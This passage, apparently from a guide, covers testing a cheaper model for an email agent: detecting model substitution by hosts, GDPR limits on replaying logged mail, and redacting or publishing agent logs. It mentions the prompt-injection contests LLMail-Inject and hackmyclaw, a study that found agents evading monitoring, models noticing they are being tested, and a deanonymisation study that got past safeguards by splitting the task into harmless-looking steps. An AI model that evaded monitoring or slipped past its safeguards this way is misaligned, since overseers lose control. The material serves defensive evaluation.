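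### Testing whether a host runs the model it names

A host could also save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Statistical tests can look for this using only the text of the replies, by checking whether they could plausibly have come from the named model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) could detect when a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B had replaced the original. Partial substitution is harder to detect. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an earlier test did no better than chance when a host used a substitute model for 20% of requests.

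Honest hosts differ too, so a test that is too sensitive will accuse them of cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by running the named model locally and measuring how surprising each reply is to it:

z = [sum of (sₜ − Hₜ)] / √[sum of σₜ²].

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of surprise under the model's predicted distribution at that point. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of a host's settings. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and compares that count with the counts from honest setups.

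On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a host swapped 10% of its replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total. It never detected one of the substitutes, the previous version of the same Qwen model on its developer's platform, when requests used default settings.

Such a test can reveal a swapped model, but passing it is little evidence of safety. *API-TAIL* deliberately treats 8-bit weights, penalties and added system prompts as legitimate, and any of these might change how an agent handles a bank request. The test also requires the weights, so the wholesaler couldn't use it on a closed model.

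### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why two copies differ, the wholesaler can replay identical prefixes through a series of setups:

| Run | Weights | Software | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---:|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Official release | Reference | – | – |
| 2 | Official release again | Reference | 1 | Chance |
| 3 | 8-bit copy | Reference | 1 | Very small rounding errors |
| 4 | 4-bit copy | Reference | 1 | Compression |
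| 5 | Official release | The firm's server | 1 | Template, parser and defaults |
| 6 | Host's copy | Host, with all settings specified | 1 | Whatever the host doesn't disclose |
| 7 | Host's copy | Host, with its default settings | 6 | The host's sampling defaults |
| 8 | 4-bit copy | The firm's server | 4 and 5 | The complete local system |

In runs 1 to 4, the tester should apply the chat template once and send every copy the same tokens. The reference software may not be able to read the 4-bit file. Kaya got around this by writing the rounded values back into a 16-bit file, which keeps the rounding errors but lets the reference software run the model. In Kaya's tests, this reproduced the effects of the real 4-bit copies to within 1.4 points.

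The tester can't inspect the host's system, but can compare the input token count the host reports with the count for the same request run locally. A higher count from the host may mean it added a system prompt, and a lower one may mean it cut the context. The tester can also check for a cut by asking about a detail at the start of a long prefix.

In an invented example, run 1 produces 20 unsafe responses from 2,000 prefixes, the 4-bit copy produces 34 and the firm's server produces 24. If the two effects added up, run 8, which combines them, would produce 38. A result of 45 might mean that compression and the server each make the other's effect worse, but a gap of 7 could easily be chance.

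The firm should compare run 8 with the expensive model it uses now, because run 8 tests the local system it would deploy. If run 8 fails, the other runs show whether to try an 8-bit copy, correct the template or choose another model; the firm may not need them if it passes. The firm should repeat run 8 whenever it changes the weights file, the template or the server software, since any of these can change the agent's behaviour even when the model's name stays the same.

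## Privacy, retention and the publication of replay data

The replays so far are possible only if the wholesaler still has six months of mail and may use it for a test. Other people wrote most of that mail, and they sent it to get invoices paid. It contains names, phone numbers, bank details and occasionally private matters, such as an illness that delayed a delivery.

### Reusing mail the firm already holds

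In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a firm stores or uses information about an identifiable person, and the UK has nearly identical rules. A work email address usually identifies somebody, so the GDPR covers almost every prefix in the log. The wholesaler is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for using it lawfully.

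The firm collected the mail to run its accounts. Without new consent, it can generally use the mail for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, what the senders would expect, how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow and what safeguards the firm has. On these criteria, the firm has a good case for replaying the mail to help decide which model will handle the same suppliers' mail, but a poor case for publishing it.

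The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires. Possible future use in testing is a weak reason to keep every prefix. A fixed replay set of a few thousand prefixes with a deletion date is much easier to defend. Deleting older data may reduce forecast accuracy very little, since OpenAI's results suggested that forecasts based on recent traffic might be better.

People can sometimes ask a firm to erase their data, for example when the firm no longer needs it. Replays make erasure harder because they create more copies. In the wholesaler's short run, the supplier's message appears in two of the three prefixes. Replaying those two through five candidate models produces ten saved requests, and a language-model grader then receives the message ten more times. It's simplest to tag every copy with the original message's ID, delete the requests and responses soon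 after the test, and keep only the grader's labels.

### Sending old mail to a new provider

A model provider that handles mail on the wholesaler's behalf is usually a processor, and the GDPR requires a contract that limits it to the wholesaler's instructions. The contract with the original model's provider doesn't cover other companies. Replaying the log through another company's model discloses the mail to that company, even if the test lasts only an hour. The wholesaler needs a contract with that company first and, if the data will leave the EU, a legal basis for the transfer. The same applies if a third company provides the grader.

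A local model avoids this disclosure if it runs on the firm's own machines, but if the machines are rented, the cloud company is a processor too. The rules on purpose, storage and erasure still apply, and the control replay still sends the mail back to the original provider.

The main providers' terms for business customers differ in what they keep:

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
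| Anthropic API, standard | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and policy enforcement |
| Anthropic's "Covered Models", including Fable 5.2 | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Nothing after the response, except where law or misuse requires it |
| OpenAI API, standard | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it |

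Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives its standard retention period, and its *API and data retention* defines zero retention. Even with zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in.

The rule for Covered Models matters most to the wholesaler, because its original model is one of them. According to Anthropic, zero retention isn't available in any workspace with access to a Covered Model. A firm that wants it for a smaller, eligible model would probably have to run that part of the replay from a separate workspace. Anthropic is also phasing in a service from autumn 2026 that lets some customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system, then in testing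 with early customers, that looks for misuse across related requests while preserving zero retention.

A control replay restarts the retention period. The original provider would normally have deleted a supplier's March message by the end of April. Replaying it on Fable 5.2 in December means Anthropic holds it again until at least January. The half-price batches also have to store requests while they wait, so the firm should check whether a zero-retention agreement covers them.

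### Contracts and confidentiality

A logged prefix contains the original model's responses as well as the mail. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms have generally given customers ownership of the outputs but barred them from using the service to develop competing models. Testing another model on a prefix is probably allowed, because it involves no training. Fine-tuning the cheaper model on the original model's logged responses, a tempting fix after a disappointing replay, is riskier and needs a careful reading of the current terms.

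The wholesaler may also have signed non-disclosure agreements with its suppliers. These might cover a negotiated price list, which the GDPR doesn't because it protects people, and some forbid passing documents to new subcontractors. If the log contains many attacks, the firm should tell the provider before replaying them, because thousands of malicious emails from one account look like abuse.

### Duties to keep logs

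Other rules can require a firm to keep records it would rather delete. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties haven't started yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and extended the deadlines. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

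An agent that answers suppliers' questions about invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that screens job applicants is. The Act requires a record of events for high-risk systems, but that record needn't include the full text of every email. A firm could keep a short event log for the required period and delete the prefixes sooner.

Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The continuing duty to preserve logs ended that September. The order did not affect API traffic under zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored it. A replay set is a stored record like any other, so if the wholesaler ends up in a dispute with a supplier, it may have to keep that supplier's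 prefixes and hand them over.

The GDPR itself may change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, reported in July that a separate proposal to amend it still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### The traffic OpenAI left out

For their forecasts, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also left out conversations with file attachments, because their software couldn't process them. Before the tests, an automatic process removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and they report only aggregate rates. The experiment with simulated tools instead used OpenAI employees' own Codex sessions.

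These limits are reasonable, but they also narrow what the results cover. People who turn off data sharing may ask about more sensitive things, and email agents often find the invoices they need in attachments. The wholesaler can include its attachments and most sensitive mail in a private replay, which is a good reason to run one before considering publication.

### What a published log would reveal

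Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, warns that agent traces can include command output, file paths, screenshots, passwords, private code and personal data. An email agent's trace also includes mail from people who have no relationship with whoever publishes the trace.

Credentials make up a small share of most logs, but publishing even one is a security risk. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes 230,935 sessions with a security agent, of which 1,059 (0.46%) contained at least one credential that the user pasted into a prompt. One access token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions. If the wholesaler's log had the same rate and sessions were independent, 1,000 published sessions would have a 99% chance of containing at least one credential.

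A log can also reveal how a firm works. *RedAct* (2026) presents a method for removing an agent's procedures from its traces before release, so that others can't copy them. The method left 29.4% of the key content in place.

### How well automatic redaction works

Most redaction software uses patterns to find text with a regular format, such as phone numbers, and a model to recognise names. Microsoft's Presidio is a widely used open-source example. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), a language model and human reviewers rechecked tutoring transcripts that a Presidio-based system had cleaned. They found 201 messages that still contained personal information, including 159 missed names.

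Redaction software can remove harmless text. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), only about half of the items Presidio labelled as dates of birth were correct, because it flagged every kind of date. An agent can't tell whether an invoice is overdue if the software has removed the due date. Presidio also couldn't detect API keys or addresses, and the test data contained 32 and 197 of these respectively. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) therefore scores redaction software on both the personal data it catches and the business terms it keeps.

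Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured both the privacy risk of agent logs and their usefulness for repairing faults. They built synthetic workflows in which an agent processed customer records, and introduced faults such as returning the wrong customer's data. They exported each log in several versions. For each version, one program tried to identify the customer from a list of 32 and another tried to repair the fault.

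| Version of the log | Customer's identity exposed (of 240 runs) | Correct output after repair (of 210 faulty runs) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw | 240 | 210 |
| Patterns replaced with placeholders | 163 | 140 |
| Identifying fields deleted | 226 | 140 |
| Presidio, default settings | 235 | 184 |
| Keyed pseudonyms | 0 | 210 |

(Twenty of the 210 outputs were correct without any repair.)

Ordinary redaction did badly on both measures. It often missed encoded identifiers, such as an email address inside a web link, while removing the evidence that an agent had opened the wrong customer's records. The pseudonyms did well on both because the software decoded each identifier first and replaced it with the same made-up token throughout a run. However, Xu and colleagues wrote that software for the same identifier formats they tested, so it would probably miss some identifiers in a real mailbox.

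Even perfect pseudonyms did not hide how many records each customer had. An attacker who knew those counts could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of 15 export methods Xu and colleagues used. Similarly, somebody who knows that a supplier sent exactly 43 invoices in March could identify that supplier in the wholesaler's log.

### Identifying people without names

The experiences a person describes can also identify them. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li used ordinary language models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because Li split the job into steps that each looked harmless. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026)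 reports that an agent named 11 scientists from the same collection, though the transcripts partly contradicted two of those matches.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities, so they also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best setups identified 47–48% of them. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that could be correctly identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of that sample.

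These people had put a lot about themselves online, so a supplier's clerk would usually be harder to find. But an attacker doesn't need to identify everyone. When Wen and Li kept only the answers the models marked as highly confident, six setups were right 89–97% of the time. An attacker could run such a model over a whole published log and keep the few reliable matches. A supplier whose warehouse burned down in March could easily be one of them.

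Pseudonymised data are still personal data for a firm that can reverse the pseudonyms. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that they might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. As identification gets easier, fewer recipients will fit that description, and a firm that offers the data as a public download cannot control who receives them.

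### Why hashed addresses aren't anonymous

A common shortcut is to replace each email address with its hash. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but an attacker can guess addresses, hash each guess and look for matches. Suppose the attacker tries 1,000 first names, 5,000 surnames, three common formats and the domains of 400 likely suppliers:

1,000 × 5,000 × 3 × 400 = 6 billion guesses.

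A good graphics card can compute billions of common hashes a second, so an attacker can recover a hashed email address by guessing in seconds. Leaked lists of real addresses make this easier. Hashes of short numbers are just as weak. IPv4, the older internet address format, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so an attacker can try them all.

Adding a salt, a piece of random text, before hashing prevents the attacker from using a table prepared in advance. It doesn't prevent guessing if the salt is public. What works is a secret key K that the firm never releases:

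token = HMAC(K, address),

where HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash. Without K, the attacker can't check a guess. The firm should first convert every spelling of an address to one form, since otherwise capital letters would produce a different token. A new key for each run stops outsiders from following one supplier across the log, although it also removes anything the agent could have learned from earlier runs.

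### When redaction changes the result

An agent that checks for fraud depends on the details that redaction removes. If the real supplier's address and the fraudster's both become "[EMAIL]", the candidate model can't detect that they differ, and it may approve a change that it would have flagged in the unredacted log.

Keyed pseudonyms fix that problem but can make fraud easier to spot than it was in the original. Fraudsters often use an address that differs from the real one by a single letter. HMAC turns the two addresses into completely different tokens, which makes the candidate model look safer. International bank account numbers contain check digits, and a random replacement usually fails the check, so a model might refuse the payment for a reason that didn't exist in the original. Replacements for similar addresses should therefore also be similar, and replacements for valid account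 numbers should pass the check.

Placeholders might also suggest to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI's study is mildly reassuring about this, at least for chat. The replayed model saw de-identified messages but mentioned being tested slightly less often than the live model, which presumably saw the originals. The study doesn't measure the effect of redaction separately, so redaction could explain some of the gap between OpenAI's replays and real use.

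The wholesaler can measure the effect directly by replaying the raw and the redacted versions of the same prefixes internally. Suppose 2,000 prefixes give these (invented) counts of unsafe responses:

| | Raw | Redacted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 8 | 9 |
| Candidate | 26 | 14 |

On the raw mail, the candidate's unsafe rate is 0.9 percentage points higher than the original's. On the redacted mail, the difference is 0.25 points, which is within a half-point margin if sampling error is ignored. Anyone who downloaded the redacted log and repeated the test would get a misleadingly good result.

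McNemar's test can check whether the change in the candidate's behaviour after redaction could be noise. If the candidate was unsafe on 15 prefixes only in the raw version and on 3 only in the redacted version, p is about 0.008. The firm should also run the raw version twice to see how many labels change without redaction. Before grading the redacted responses, it should convert the tokens back to the original values so that the same rule applies to both versions. The firm needs to release only the comparison.

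### Consent and content in existing collections

Public collections of prompts and agent runs differ in how they obtained people's agreement and in what they left in:

| Collection | How people agreed | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Explicit opt-in for free chatbot access | Anonymised conversations |
| LLMail-Inject | Took part in an attack contest | All submissions, with anonymous team IDs |
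| The email challenge | Sending an email counted as agreement | A log without the emails' text |
| SWE-chat | Installed a logger and pushed logs to a public branch | Sessions with names and credentials automatically removed |
| AgentLogs | No separate opt-in | Logs that were already visible on GitHub |

Williams and colleagues report that WildChat's opt-in explicitly covered publication. That is clearer consent than most collections have, but a user who pasted in a colleague's email could not consent for that colleague.

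LLMail-Inject has the fewest privacy problems because the mailbox was synthetic and contestants wrote their emails to be attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues released every submission from both phases of the contest, along with its timestamp, the defence it faced and which steps succeeded. The team IDs don't identify anyone, but a tester can use them to group attacks from the same people, which is necessary for the statistical analysis. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the organisers of one comparable competition didn't release their data and those of another published only part of a lower-quality set.

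According to the contest's site, hackmyclaw (2026), anyone who emailed Fiu in Irarrázaval's challenge agreed that he could share the body of the message on the site and as an example of prompt injection. He promised not to share the sender's address or use the email for any other purpose. The public log lists senders and times but not what they wrote, so nobody else can replay the attacks from it. The terms don't mention sending the emails to other AI companies, and running them through a local model fits the promise better. The organiser of a future contest could ask for permission to replay entries on other models, but would still need to read the messages before publishing them, since people put names and addresses in their signatures.

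Collections of coding sessions contain much longer texts. Baumann and colleagues included only projects whose licences allow redistribution, left out images, and used Presidio and the credential scanner TruffleHog. Stanford's ethics board judged the study exempt from full review. The paper describes removing personal data from prompts and responses but doesn't mention tool results, which contain most of the text by other people in an agent's log. Opt-in collection also affects who is in the data, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logger.

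Richards and colleagues gathered the logs in AgentLogs without asking developers, because GitHub shows agent sessions in public projects to anyone and its policies allow people to collect public data. They kept only the login name, ID number and creation date from user profiles, but they describe no redaction of the logs themselves, which anyone may reuse under a Creative Commons licence. Not asking avoids the bias of opt-in, but public information can still be personal data, and a developer who later deletes a project can't delete the copies. Most of the sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* came from a search of public projects where the owners had stored their chat histories, perhaps without expecting researchers to read them.

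Other releases, such as TraceLab, omit so much that they cannot be replayed. One public trace used in *TokTier* (2026) has filler text of the same length in place of every model response, but keeps commands, file paths and much of the program output word for word. This suits research on server speed, but it removes the agent's decisions, which a safety replay needs, and keeps some of the text that poses the greatest privacy risk.

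Kim and colleagues set the best example for a small study. Their software replaced names and keys on each participant's own computer, showed the participant every replacement, and only then uploaded the part of the session that the replay needed. This works well for 16 developers who are present to check the replacements, but it wouldn't work for the wholesaler's suppliers, who aren't there to look at their messages.

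### Training data and attackers

Publishing logs benefits safety research. Baumann and colleagues list several safety studies that have used SWE-chat, including one that found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions. Lim and Neo could continue real sessions with models from three companies only because someone had published those sessions.

But published logs also become training data. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026), which announced that users could upload traces "as-is", lists building training data as one use. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* asks developers to donate sessions for that purpose, after their own computers have removed paths, usernames and secrets. The makers of opentraces, a similar tool, warn that "no redaction is perfect". A missed name is harder to fix than a missed password, which can be changed, because nobody can reliably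 remove a name from a trained model.

Training a model on replay data also makes that data a poor test of the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using the attacks that triggered the email tool to train software that detects injections. A model trained on those emails may resist them in a replay but still obey new ones. The same could happen with the wholesaler's mail, so a firm that publishes some prefixes should keep others private for testing later models. It can add a marker asking developers to leave the published data out of training, but this helps only if they look for the marker.

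Attackers can use a public log too. In the competition described earlier, attacks that had beaten a strong model often worked on many others, so publishing an attack that still works is dangerous. Publishing old attacks that current models resist is less of a concern, and it gives other firms a useful test. It seems sensible to report working attacks to the provider first and publish only their success rates and general type in the meantime. The firm should also remove the details of its own defences, since an attacker who has the exact system prompt and tool list can practise against a copy.

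### Alternatives to publishing the log

Gated access means giving the log only to people who identify themselves and sign an agreement not to identify anyone in it, share it or train models on it. This deters casual misuse and gives the firm someone to hold responsible. But the firm can't check what happens on another organisation's computers, and sharing the log with each new recipient is a new disclosure under the GDPR. Gated access is reasonable when a university wants to study redacted coding sessions, but it is a poor way to share unredacted supplier mail.

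Instead of releasing its log, a firm can run outside researchers' tests itself. A researcher sends a grader or a set of model weights, and the firm runs them on the private log and returns only the results. The tests use the original text, so redaction doesn't distort the results. This works best for local models, because testing another company's closed model would still require sending it the logged emails. The firm also has to read the submitted code, which could hide an email in its output. It has to limit how many questions a researcher may ask, because the answers to many narrow questions can reveal a single record.

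Outsiders have to trust that the firm ran the test honestly. To make this easier, the firm can publish a hash of the complete replay set before the test, made with a secret random salt. An auditor who later inspects the set can use the hash to check whether the firm has since removed awkward cases. Nobody can recover the mail from the hash by guessing, because they would have to guess the random salt as well as months of mail.

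Synthetic rewrites keep the structure of a case but invent the people, companies and amounts. They can be good enough to publish, but not if only a few details are changed. When Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy only halved, and some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. The firm should write a new story around the same decision, such as whether to accept a change of bank account, and replay both versions to check that they produce similar results.

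Rewriting also tends to change how common each kind of case is. *Trace2Eval* (2026) builds a benchmark of 129 tasks from 20,000 anonymised coding traces. It matches the mix of tasks to real use but also selects tasks that separate good agents from weak ones. Such a set can rank models, but a 2% failure rate on it doesn't mean a 2% failure rate in live use.

Publishing only aggregate results, as OpenAI did with its private traffic, protects people best, but it prevents outsiders from finding a grading error or testing another model. Small counts can also identify people, as the attack on customers' record counts showed. If a table lists one unsafe response to a pharmaceutical supplier, anyone who knows the firm has only one such supplier can identify it, so publishers should merge rare categories.

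The wholesaler's best option is probably to publish aggregate results with a few dozen invented cases. It can release the number of prefixes and suppliers, both models' unsafe counts, the grader's error rates, the harness and the exact model versions without releasing any emails. Other firms could then run the same procedure on their own mail and learn more about their own risk than they would from the wholesaler's log.
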